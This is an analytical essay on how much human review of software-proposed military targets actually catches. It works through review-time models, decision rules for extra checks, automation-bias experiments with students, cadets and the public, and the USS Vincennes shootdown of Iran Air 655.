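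A person may also start with an opinion. In the model, someone who believes with probability P that the object is a target starts at D × ln[P/(1 − P)] instead of zero. Nguyen and colleagues study a bias carried over from the previous decision in a series, and find that it shortens an ideal observer's next decision without necessarily reducing its accuracy. A machine's recommendation can have a similar effect. A reviewer who believes that nine proposals in ten are right, and is content to be 90 per cent sure, starts at the threshold and approves without examining any evidence.

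A reviewer who insists on 99 per cent certainty does examine the proposals, but she expects most of them to be right, so she needs less evidence to approve one than to reject it. With D at 1, she takes about 2.4 units of time to decide on a sound proposal and approves about 9 per cent of the wrong ones. A reviewer with no prior opinion would take 4.5 units and approve 1 per cent. Only 1 per cent of the proposals the first reviewer approves are wrong, because wrong proposals are rare. But if the machine deteriorates until only 70 per cent of its proposals are right, and nobody tells her, that share rises to nearly 4 per cent.

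In the accumulation model, extra time improves accuracy because the errors in the evidence are random and average out. If a file lists the wrong occupant for a building, studying that file for another ten minutes will not correct the error. The model therefore probably describes judgments from blurred video better than judgments from an old database entry.

### An invented example of review time

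The following figures are invented. Twenty reviewers work ten hours a day, which gives 12,000 minutes of review. Software proposes targets, and 10 per cent of its proposals are wrong. A reviewer who spends t minutes on a wrong proposal has this chance of catching the error:

Chance of catching it = 1 − e^(−t/6)

Under this formula, reviewers catch about 63 per cent of the remaining errors in every six minutes of work. The formula also assumes that they never reject a sound proposal.

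At 1,000 proposals a day, each proposal gets 12 minutes of review, and about 14 of the 100 wrong ones pass. At 5,000 a day, each gets 2.4 minutes, and about 335 of the 500 wrong ones pass. Five times as many proposals therefore lead to about 25 times as many missed errors. The force also approves 4,500 real targets instead of 900, so a commander might prefer to compare percentages. By that measure, the wrong share of the approved list rises from 1.5 to 6.9 per cent.

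The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time in the 5,000-a-day case.

| Assumption | Minutes per proposal | Wrong proposals | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 2.4 | 500 | 335 |
| Machine wrong 2% of the time | 2.4 | 100 | 67 |
| Machine wrong 0.4% of the time | 2.4 | 20 | 13 |
| 40 reviewers | 4.8 | 500 | 225 |
| 100 reviewers | 12 | 500 | 68 |
| 181 reviewers | 21.7 | 500 | 13 |
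| Half the errors invisible to reviewers | 2.4 | 500 | 418 |
| Half invisible, 100 reviewers | 12 | 500 | 284 |

A more accurate machine helps a lot. One that is wrong 2 per cent of the time restores roughly the original error rate per proposal, but restoring the original number of errors requires a machine 25 times as accurate as before. Five times as many reviewers restore the 12 minutes but let 68 errors through, because there are more errors to find. Returning to about 14 errors takes 181 reviewers.

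In the last two rows, reviewers see the same data as the machine, and faults in that data cause half the machine's errors. Review cannot catch those 250 errors, so 284 still pass even after hiring 80 more people. In the slow case, about 57 errors pass instead of 14. The ratio between the fast and slow cases falls from 25 to about seven, but only because careful review catches fewer errors under this assumption.

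The ratio also depends on the six minutes in the formula, which nobody measured. If errors were so obvious that the figure was one minute, practically none would pass at the slow pace and about 45 at the fast one. If the figure was an hour, about 82 would pass at the slow pace and 480 at the fast one, so errors would grow only slightly faster than the workload. Speeding up therefore increases errors by the largest factor where the original review was working well. A force could measure its own speed-accuracy curve by inserting known errors into practice lists and varying the time per proposal.

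### When one more check is worth the wait

Time also has a cost on the battlefield. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, formalised this for engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines in the 1990s. Those engineers sometimes had to decide quickly whether to stop an engine burn, and both a wrong decision and a late one could destroy the Shuttle. The expected value of taking action A at time t is:

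EU(A, t) = Σ p(Hⱼ | E) × u(A, Hⱼ, t)

Each Hⱼ is a possible state of the world, E is the evidence so far, p(Hⱼ | E) is the probability of that state given the evidence, and u is the value of taking the action in that state at that time. Horvitz and Barry value an extra piece of information by comparing the best action after reviewing it with the best action taken sooner without it. The information is worth reviewing if the later action has the higher expected value. If the information could not change the action, reviewing it has no benefit and the delay only lowers the action's expected value.

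For targeting, the rule is to make one more check while its expected benefit exceeds the expected cost of delay. A simple version is:

p × q × L > (1 − p) × r × V

Here p is the probability that the target is wrong, q is the chance that the check would reveal this, and L is the harm of attacking a wrong target. r is the chance that the delay lets a real target escape or strike, and V is the loss if it does. This version leaves out the further loss from a check that sometimes rejects real targets.

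Suppose a crew is tracking what appears to be an incoming missile, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it is a friendly or civilian aircraft. Another identification query would reveal half of such mistakes. In invented units, shooting down the wrong aircraft does 100 units of harm and letting the missile through does 50. The query would therefore prevent an expected 0.05 × 0.5 × 100, or 2.5, units of harm. Early in the engagement, the delay might raise the missile's chance of getting through by only two percentage points. That adds an expected 0.95 × 0.02 × 50, or 0.95, units of harm, so the crew should check. Near the last moment for launching an interceptor, the delay might raise that chance by ten points, adding 4.75 units, so the crew should fire.

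The answer changes again if the chance of a mistake is 20 per cent. The benefit of the query rises to 10 and the harm from the late delay falls to 4, so the crew should check even at that late stage. The crew cannot justify skipping the check by saying that a missile is coming, because the check is how they would find out whether it is a missile.

Another example is a building that may be an enemy headquarters, with the same 5 per cent chance of error, the same harm from a mistaken attack and the same chance that a check will catch an error. Each check takes a day, during which the headquarters has a 1 per cent chance of moving, and losing it counts as a loss of 20. The first check has an expected benefit of 2.5 and an expected loss of about 0.2. If it finds nothing wrong, the chance of error falls to about 2.6 per cent, and a second check has an expected benefit of about 1.3. With these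 numbers, only the first four checks are worth making.

That sequence assumes each check uses fresh evidence. If the second analyst rereads the first analyst's file, the second check may add almost nothing, and the commander should not wait for it. A fixed building usually leaves time for checking, but delay would do more harm if the headquarters were directing an attack that day.

The rule can fail when staff underestimate p. An officer who is certain that a building is a headquarters sets p at zero, which means no check is ever worthwhile under the rule. Yet dangerous errors are often ones that nobody suspected. A force would do better to estimate p from its record of past mistakes with similar targets than from the staff's confidence.

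### When automation buys time for checking

Supporters of automation reasonably object to the review-time example that analysts spend much of their day searching databases, lining up maps and copying coordinates. If software does this in seconds, analysts can use the saved time for judgement, and the same force could become both faster and more careful.

To extend the example, suppose that at 1,000 proposals a day, reviewers spend nine of their 12 minutes per proposal collecting documents and three examining them, and that only the examination catches errors. About 61 of the 100 errors pass. If software cuts the collecting to one minute and reviewers spend the other 11 on examination, only about 16 errors pass. If the command instead keeps the examination at three minutes and raises the load to 3,000 proposals a day, about 182 errors pass. Between these two options, the load could rise to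 about 1,680 proposals a day before the number of missed errors exceeded the original 61.

The argument therefore holds only if reviewers get the time the software saves. For that to happen, the software must take over work other than judgement, and the command must limit the number of proposals. Checking the software's output must also take less time than the software saves. Comparing coordinates with a no-strike list probably meets this condition, because a person can quickly confirm a reported match. A score built from hundreds of weak clues may not, because the reviewer would have to work out how the software reached it.

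Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, apply this last objection to the hardest case, nuclear early warning. A missile typically hits less than 30 minutes after launch. Supporters hope that AI will detect launches sooner and leave leaders more of that time. Amoroso and colleagues reply that good average accuracy does not show whether a particular alarm is real, and that the stakes are high enough to require a systematic check of each one. The software may also make mistakes no person would make, and its reasoning may be opaque. Checking an alarm could take as much time as the AI saved, or more.

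This warning is sound, but it comes without timings, so it shows only that the gain may disappear. If software detected a launch two minutes earlier and a separate sensor could confirm it in one minute, leaders would still gain a minute. The argument is strongest where no separate sensor exists.

Amoroso and colleagues see a different problem in the reported Israeli use of targeting software in Gaza, where superiors caused the time shortage by pressing staff to keep up with the software. Faster software does not give staff more time if commanders respond by asking for more targets.

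Software can also save time by showing less. On Horvitz and Barry's display, the panel for an engine with a problem expanded while the others stayed small and in their usual places, and engineers could still call up any data. A target file designed the same way would show a new clinic sign at the top and leave out the tenth photograph of the roof. But the software can rank information only by its model of the situation. If the model doesn't include the possibility that a headquarters might move out, the software will rank evidence of the move as unimportant. Horvitz and Barry acknowledged that such models can be incomplete and wanted systems to assess confidence in their conclusions.

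Reviewers could also spend more time on some proposals than on others. Suppose software can sort the original 5,000 proposals so that 1,000 doubtful ones contain 400 of the 500 errors. If reviewers spend all their time on those 1,000, at 12 minutes each, the number of errors that pass falls from 335 to about 154 with no extra staff. However, nobody then looks at the other 4,000 targets, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to verify each one.

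### When a human approver adds no check

Two checks are worth much more than one if they fail for different reasons. Let m₁ and m₂ be the share of errors that each check misses. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past both is m₁ × m₂. In general it is:

m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

ρ is the correlation between the misses, with 0 for none and 1 for complete overlap. Suppose an automatic filter and a human approver each miss 10 per cent of errors. With no correlation, 1 per cent of errors pass both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 per cent pass. With complete overlap, 10 per cent pass, because even a skilled, diligent and well-rested approver would catch none of the errors the filter missed.

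The approver's misses overlap with the machine's when the approver works from the same sensor, the same old database entry or a summary that the machine wrote, or when the approver defers to the machine. A person using the same data may still catch some of the machine's errors, for example by recognising a school bus in an image that confused the software, but cannot notice a fact that is missing from the data.

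Douer and Meyer offer a way to measure how much an approver contributes:

Human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final outcome, attack or no attack, and Y is the machine's classification. The entropy H(Z) measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and H(Z | Y) measures how unpredictable it remains once the machine's classification is known. Entropy is −Σ p × log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome. The human share is H(Z | Y) / H(Z). Suppose the machine labels half of all objects as targets and the operator follows it 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the label is "target". The human share is then about 29 per cent. If the operator always follows the machine, the share is zero, even though every attack needs a person's approval.

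In their analysis, the human share is often low even when the person has a major role on paper. Their model favors the human in one respect, because it assumes that person and machine observe uncorrelated properties of the object, such as its appearance and its radio emissions. It also ignores time pressure. In the model, a rational operator who knows that the machine is reliable should become readier to attack when it labels an object a target, so a low share does not necessarily mean that the operator is lazy. Experiments are needed to determine whether real people defer to the machine more than its record justifies.

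The measure is also a flawed guide to safety, because an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent. The outcome would not depend on the machine. An operator must be able to influence the outcome to act as a check, but that influence doesn't make the check a good one. Judging how good it is requires counting how many of the machine's wrong proposals the operator rejects, and how many of its right proposals the operator rejects as well.

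## Experiments on displays, time pressure and machine advice

In the accumulation model, a reviewer who expects a machine to be right needs little evidence to agree with it. Experiments can show how much real people rely on a machine and whether they notice when it is wrong. Researchers typically give volunteers a simulated military task with computer advice, some of it deliberately wrong. They then compare the volunteers' answers with those of people who had correct advice, no advice or a different display.

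Much of the work on displays was done between 1990 and 2007. The computers in these studies ranked a handful of options, which is very different from searching satellite images or phone records for targets. The work is still useful because it compared screens that only present information with screens that also recommend an answer, and designers today have to choose between the two.

### Choosing which missile to divert

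In the early 2000s, the US Navy was designing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight. The Navy expected to launch as many as 128 missiles in one strike. If a new target appeared, such as an air-defence launcher that had just begun transmitting, the controller would have to pick a missile to divert. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether the computer should recommend which missile to divert.

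They divided levels of automation into ten steps and asked which suited each part of the controller's job. Finding the missiles that could reach the target seemed suited to a computer, because it meant checking each one's fuel and warhead against fixed rules. Choosing the best of them was harder to automate, because a controller might know something the software did not, for example that intelligence analysts expected another urgent target soon.

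The experiment was done on paper instead of a computer. Sixty-four students from a systems engineering class at the University of Virginia trained for about an hour and a half and passed a quiz, which six others failed. Each student then worked through two scenarios using a printed table of missiles and targets that showed the minutes left to decide on each possible diversion. In one scenario, the table also had circles ranking three candidate missiles, from white for a poor fit to black for the best. For half of the students, the top choice was wrong because the ranking did not take into account a piece of intelligence. Students circled their answers while classmates timed them with stopwatches.

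The ranking made students significantly faster, but overall it did not make them significantly more accurate. Students with a wrong ranking made more mistakes than those with a right one (p = 0.024; chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 40), but took no longer to decide. A student who noticed that the intelligence contradicted the ranking would probably have paused, so the lack of delay suggests that many did not notice.

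The experiment is too small to support strong conclusions. Each student made only one decision with the ranking. The statistical test is designed for paired answers, but no student saw both a right and a wrong ranking. Students with the wrong ranking also had an extra fact to absorb, so their problem may have been harder. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledged that they had not established cause and effect. For the next prototype, they chose the cautious design, in which the computer would find the available missiles but not rank them.

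Sharkey relies too heavily on Cummings's missile research in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. He chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on autonomous weapons. He cites the research as evidence that it is unacceptable for software to select a target and a person merely to approve it. But the operators in it were allocating missiles, and nobody asked them to judge whether a target was lawful. The students' paper aid is also closer to a design that Sharkey would accept under some conditions, in which a person chooses from a list and has enough time to deliberate. The experiment gives stronger support to his warning that people may simply take the top item on a ranked list than to his ban.

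### Showing information or recommending an answer

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, distinguish information automation, which gathers and organises data, from decision automation, which recommends or selects an action. They describe a 1990 experiment by Crocoll and Coury in which people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. A machine gave some participants information about the aircraft's status and others a recommended identity, and neither was perfectly reliable. The machine's errors harmed participants' performance more when it recommended an identity.

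Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman extended this in 2007 with a simulated "sensor-to-shooter" task. Participants looked at a map with enemy units in red, friendly battalions in yellow, artillery in green and a blue headquarters. They had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and pick a friendly unit to attack it. The computer helped in one of four ways:

- It listed the possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, and left the choice to the operator.
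- It listed all the pairings in order of priority.
- It gave the best three.
- It gave only the best one.

The list of facts is information automation, and the other versions are decision automation. The researchers also set the computer to be right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

Parasuraman and colleagues report that all the versions improved accuracy when the computer was correct. Recommendations helped more than the list of facts, and a single best choice helped most. Correct recommendations also made decisions significantly faster. When the computer was wrong, accuracy fell drastically with every kind of recommendation but not with the list of facts.

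The full ranked list also did harm when its recommendation was wrong, even though it kept every option on the screen. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that a ranking lets people skip the work of judging how good each option is, which they would still have to do if given only the facts. Replacing a single proposal with a ranked list may therefore help less than it seems.

Wrong advice also did more harm when the computer was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent. People who rarely see a machine fail have less reason to check it. More accurate software may therefore not fully solve the problem, because people may become less likely to catch the errors that remain.

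It doesn't follow that recommendations are a bad idea. Let r be the share of recommendations that are right, A the operator's accuracy when they are right, and B the accuracy when they are wrong:

Average accuracy = r × A + (1 − r) × B

Suppose, with invented figures, that operators are right 95 per cent of the time when the machine's recommendation is right, 40 per cent when it is wrong, and 85 per cent when they have only an information display. If the machine is right 80 per cent of the time, operators with recommendations average 84 per cent, slightly worse than with the plain display. The two are equal when the machine is right about 82 per cent of the time. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, operators average about 92 per cent. Even if they trusted the machine so much that their accuracy when it was wrong fell to 20 per cent, they would still average about 91 per cent.

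Parasuraman and colleagues recommend only a moderate level of automation for dangerous decisions, with a person making the final choice, unless the machine is perfectly reliable. The better argument for requiring perfect reliability is that some mistakes do more harm than others, since the requirement looks too strict if judged by average accuracy alone. In the Rovira experiment, every red unit was already known to be an enemy, so a mistake meant attacking a less dangerous enemy unit or sending the wrong battalion. If the machine's rare mistakes include targeting hospitals, a force might sensibly accept lower average accuracy in return for catching more of those mistakes.

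Pilots with a lot of relevant experience showed similar results. As Cummings and Guerlain recount, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested aids for handling ice buildup in flight. Pilots with an aid did better than those without one when its advice was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder recommended displays that describe the situation over displays that tell the pilot what to do, unless the advice is perfectly reliable.

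The US THAAD system, a fielded weapon that intercepts ballistic missiles, shows how one military has divided these jobs. According to Parasuraman and colleagues, it is highly automated in gathering data, analysing it and selecting a response, but leaves a person in control of carrying out the response. These experiments suggest that wrong advice does the most damage in this arrangement, because the machine has already selected a response when the decision reaches the person. However, military crews have far more training than students, and a ballistic missile may leave no time for any other arrangement.

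### When time runs short

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues used a strike-planning task to try to find out what happens to the same person when time gets shorter, which none of these comparisons shows. Participants, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, matched Tomahawk missiles to missions. Each missile had to have the right warhead and navigation equipment. A good plan also gave priority to important missions, used missiles that were likely to hit and took account of when each ship was due back in port. Participants could make the matches by hand or ask the computer for a plan. The computer's plans never broke the fixed rules but were usually not the best available.

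In the low-pressure version, participants had five minutes. The high-pressure version began in the same way, but after three and a half minutes new orders reversed the priorities, so that low-priority missions became urgent. Participants then had a minute and a half to plan again. The odds of participants using the computer more often were twice as high under pressure (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Their overall performance did not change significantly.

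This fits the idea that people in a hurry delegate more, but participants under pressure also had to redo their plan, which could be a reason to ask for help even with plenty of time. The lack of a significant change in performance is weak evidence that performance held steady, because the analysis included only 16 people. Boussemart and colleagues also suggest that the computer's help may have offset harm from the time pressure.

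The interviews are more informative. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the computer when the orders changed, but had felt too pressed to think of it. Others refused to use it because they did not know the algorithm and had heard that its plans were imperfect. The best result under pressure came from someone who thought the computer's plan was good enough, accepted it and then changed the assignments of two missiles. This is the best case for automation under time pressure, in which the machine produces an acceptable draft and the person uses the remaining time to improve it. It worked because the computer's plan could be mediocre but never broke a fixed rule. Starting from a list of proposed targets that may include civilians is much less safe.

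Army participants in *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* had only 20 seconds to respond with a mouse click in each of 54 rounds, while a human or a machine told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the commands might be wrong and that they had to judge for themselves whether to engage. Participants reported a lower workload when they took directions from the computer than when they took them from a human, but they were less accurate and had poorer situational awareness. Less experienced users ignored the directions and engaged as they saw fit.

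Less effort and worse results are consistent with people obeying without thinking. But lower accuracy alone cannot show whether they obeyed wrong commands or ignored right ones, since both reduce it. The novices show that people don't automatically defer to a machine. Most participants said they preferred instructions from a human, so a soldier may dislike a machine's directions and still check less when following them.

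Other parts of the display can also take up an operator's time. Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, gave 42 Navy participants a simulated Tomahawk control station with two screens. One showed a map of missiles and targets. The other showed the table for choosing missiles and a chat window, where the experimenters asked questions such as how many targets the missiles had destroyed. Participants had been told repeatedly that diverting missiles to urgent targets was their most important task and answering questions the least. Many still answered every question before turning to the urgent target.

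Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering messages ten seconds after an alert about a new target. Chattiness had a correlation of −0.29 with a score that combined speed and accuracy, so it accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation. Cummings called the analysis exploratory because she had not planned it. The reported p-value of 0.008 implies about 80 observations, which suggests that she counted most participants twice. That would make the result somewhat less certain than it looks. Poor performance could also have led to chattiness, if people who found the targeting task difficult turned to the chat because it was easier.

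Even so, the behaviour is striking because these naval personnel had a clear order of priorities. They may have acted this way because the messages asked them to report something to a superior. In target verification, a reviewer who nominally has two minutes may therefore not spend all of it on the target. Dividing hours by proposals, as in the earlier examples, overestimates review time if the same person also has to answer the headquarters chat.

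### West Point cadets and members of the public

Experiments in the 2020s have measured more directly how often people follow wrong advice and reject right advice. The largest was by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), who surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft, with advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". They were more likely to change their answers when told that the adviser was well tested. Over-reliance also varied with how much they knew about AI, in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge tend to be overconfident. The study provides little evidence about experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of its questions about AI correctly.

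Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, then gave the same task to future army officers. In May 2025 they emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory course at the US military academy at West Point, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

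Participants first learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and immediate feedback. They then classified ten more with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the image obscured. The first five were easier, and participants could still work out the right answer from what they saw. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

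After each answer, participants received advice in about eight rounds out of nine and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. They chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time under either description.

Participants in this experiment committed to an answer before they heard the machine's, which probably reduced over-reliance. In the missile studies, the students with the paper table saw the ranking and the facts together. Targeting software usually presents them together too, because its proposal brings the target to the reviewer's attention. The cadets may therefore have done better than they would with a list of proposed targets.

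The main results were:

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice, from the summary tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer after advice, from the text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an adjusted share of easy rounds where it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
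| "Rejected" right AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues do not explain why there are two different pairs of switching rates. Including or excluding the rounds without advice would account for far too little of the difference. The most likely explanation is that the rates in the text cover only the easier rounds. The published counts support this for the public. If members of the public had changed their answers in 23 per cent of the easy rounds with AI advice, about 59 per cent of that advice would have to have been right, but the experimenters made right and wrong advice equally likely. A rate of about 12 per cent implies that 48 per cent was right, which is much closer to an even split.

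On that reading, the public changed about 34 per cent of their answers in the hard rounds, and the cadets about 22 per cent. This would make sense, since taking advice is more reasonable when part of the aircraft is hidden. The reading is an inference from the totals, but the comparison between the groups doesn't depend on it, because with either pair of figures the public changed their answers between 1.6 and 1.8 times as often as the cadets.

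The two pairs of rates for following wrong advice are easier to reconcile. The lower pair is the number of mistakes divided by all the easy rounds with AI advice, including the half in which the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. The higher pair covers only rounds with wrong advice, and is adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The higher pair is the one to use for verification because it measures how often people follow the machine when it is wrong. Those rates are about one in 12 for cadets and a little under one in five for the public.

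Cadets had about 61 per cent lower odds of following wrong advice, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 19 to 81 per cent. The interval is wide partly because the cadets made this mistake only 20 times in total.

Kahn and colleagues think that the cadets' training, including in AI, may explain the difference. Cadets were more sceptical about AI's accuracy. Among the public, people who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to change their answer when a well-tested system disagrees, but this counts as automation bias in the experiment if the system is wrong.

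Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this problem, and the difference between the groups remained after the adjustment. But a score out of five is a rough measure of skill, so some of the problem probably remains. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public came from nine countries. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and the cadets answered in 2025. The study is decent evidence that these cadets were harder to mislead, but weaker evidence that their AI training was the reason.

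The figures for algorithm aversion are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues found similar rates in the two groups, far above the rates of automation bias, and concluded that training which reduces one error may not reduce the other. But they counted advice as followed only when a participant changed an answer to match it. The cadets had AI advice in 516 easy rounds. The advice should have been right in about half of these, or 258, and the cadets are recorded as rejecting it in 229, or 89 per cent. Since the cadets scored 77 per cent during practice, they would already have given the right answer in most of those rounds and had nothing to change.

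If the count includes those people, as the totals suggest, it greatly overstates how often anyone rejected good advice. It could also hide a real difference between the groups, because the cadets would more often have been right to begin with. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. People did make both kinds of mistake, but the claim that aversion was several times as common as bias is unreliable.

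Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent) as when it was described as still being tested (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was human or a machine made little difference. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response to the testing label as good calibration. Test results are ordinarily a sensible reason to trust a system, but in this experiment the "well tested" and "still being tested" advisers were wrong equally often, so the label was no guide to accuracy. An out-of-date or overoptimistic label on a real targeting screen could presumably have the same influence.

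Automation bias is only part of the reason wrong proposals get past the person checking them. If cadets' first answers in the easy rounds were as accurate as in practice, then in 23 per cent of the rounds with wrong advice they would already have made the same mistake as the machine before receiving its advice. In another 8 per cent, they would have switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The wrong identification would therefore stand in about 31 per cent of these rounds, and probably more, because the practice rounds had no time limit. Better recognition skills might reduce that figure more than warnings about automation bias would.

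The study does not show how much harm the time limit did, because Kahn and colleagues report no separate results for 7 and 10 seconds, and the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft. To isolate the effect of time, an experiment would need to show the same images with the same wrong advice for different lengths of time. Even a simple version, with 5, 10, 20 and 60 seconds, would help to estimate the kind of review-time curve that was invented for the earlier examples.

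### What laboratory tasks leave out

In the aircraft task, participants had to classify each aircraft as friendly or hostile, with no option for an airliner, which is neither. In the missile and battlefield experiments, the targets had already been classified as enemies. No participant had to determine whether a target was lawful, which can depend on who uses a building now or whether a wounded soldier has stopped fighting. Experimenters also need to know the correct answer for certain, while a reviewer may have reports that conflict or leave the question open. The experiments can show whether people look for evidence against a recommendation, but not whether they would recognise evidence that a target is unlawful, such as signs that a headquarters has become a clinic.

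Machine errors were also unusually common in these experiments. The advice was wrong half the time in the cadet study and 20 or 40 per cent of the time in the Rovira experiment, because experimenters need enough errors to measure. A force would be unlikely to buy software that was wrong so often. Lyell and Coiera, in a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with a machine that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Real operators, who might see one error in hundreds of proposals, could therefore catch a smaller share of errors than the cadets did. But they would also face fewer errors, so the total harm might still be lower.

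The stakes were small as well. Cadets received 0.1 per cent of their course marks for taking part, and the best strike planner won a $60 gift certificate. It isn't clear how real stakes would change the results. People might examine the evidence more closely if they could kill civilians, but stop sooner if they feared an incoming missile. An officer who expects an inquiry might follow the machine's advice or reject it, depending on which seems easier to defend.

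Fatigue probably makes reviewers miss more errors, but these studies give no basis for estimating how many more. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* took about half an hour, and the strike-planning experiment took an hour. None of them resembles the tenth hour of a night shift, after several hundred proposals that all turned out to be sound.

Nearly everyone in these experiments also decided alone. In a real team, the person who sees a problem may be the most junior one present, and has to persuade somebody else before the decision changes. The US Navy came closer to real conditions with TADMUS (tactical decision making under stress), a programme it set up after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its laboratory had six linked workstations that imitated a cruiser's combat information centre, so researchers could observe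 a whole team under pressure.

Rank can also produce the same result as automation bias without anyone trusting the machine. Kahn and colleagues point out that under standard procedures, staff might have to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. An officer who approves a doubtful proposal to follow such a procedure, or because a superior wants 100 targets by evening, may know that the software could be wrong. Testing cadets one at a time would not reveal this, and Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with teams.

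## Inquiries into air-defence shootdowns

Inquiries into shootdowns examine real engagements, which involve the fear, rank and real missiles that experiments with volunteers leave out. Investigators can often recover radar recordings, radio tapes and a log of the buttons operators pressed, and use them to reconstruct the sequence of events to the second. After the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. The official investigation found that it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

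An inquiry can't show how often the same equipment worked, because it begins with a failure. If one console led to disaster once in 10,000 uses and another ten times as often, investigators of a single disaster could not tell which console they were examining. The Vincennes investigators counted 150 radio challenges by US ships in the region over the previous month, 125 to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, but they did not reconstruct what operators saw on those occasions.

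Recordings show what data the computers held, which may differ from what anyone noticed. Armed forces also usually investigate their own shootdowns. For example, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Vincennes investigation, was on the staff of the regional command responsible for the ship.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines share with the Iranian air force. The aircraft was 27 minutes late and heading towards the ship. One of the ship's guns had a live round stuck in it, so the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to aim the other, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the operations room.

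The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) gives a precise account of the next seven minutes because Aegis, the ship's combined radar, computer and weapon-control system, recorded the aircraft from take-off to impact. Times here are in GMT.

| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
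| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders require for anything from Iran |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | Its track number changes from 4474 to 4131 |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | Crew members report an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer suggests it may be an airliner |
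| 06:52 | 22 | 9,200 | By later testimony, an operator reports falling altitude |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | The frigate Sides gives the last warning on the civilian emergency frequency |
| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 | Five seconds later, the captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The missile hits, and all 290 people on board die |

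The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

Rogers and his senior officers faced four large screens, each 42 inches square. The screens could show a track's position, course and speed, with a text label of up to 24 characters, but they could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared as a number on a small readout at each console, among about ten other items. The readout did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare two readings to find out. Rogers did not normally use his own readout and relied on operators who, he said, were better trained to read it.

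Aircraft transponders reply to queries in several modes. Airliners and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II, and US intelligence associated the Mode II code 1100 with Iranian F-14s. At about 06:50, the ship's identification supervisor reported that code, but Aegis recorded only a Mode III reply from the Airbus throughout the flight.

The supervisor was using a separate identification console that received replies from a small area. This area did not follow the Airbus after he selected it, and he did not move the area away from the airport for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day also carried radio signals unusually far. Fogarty concluded that the console had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

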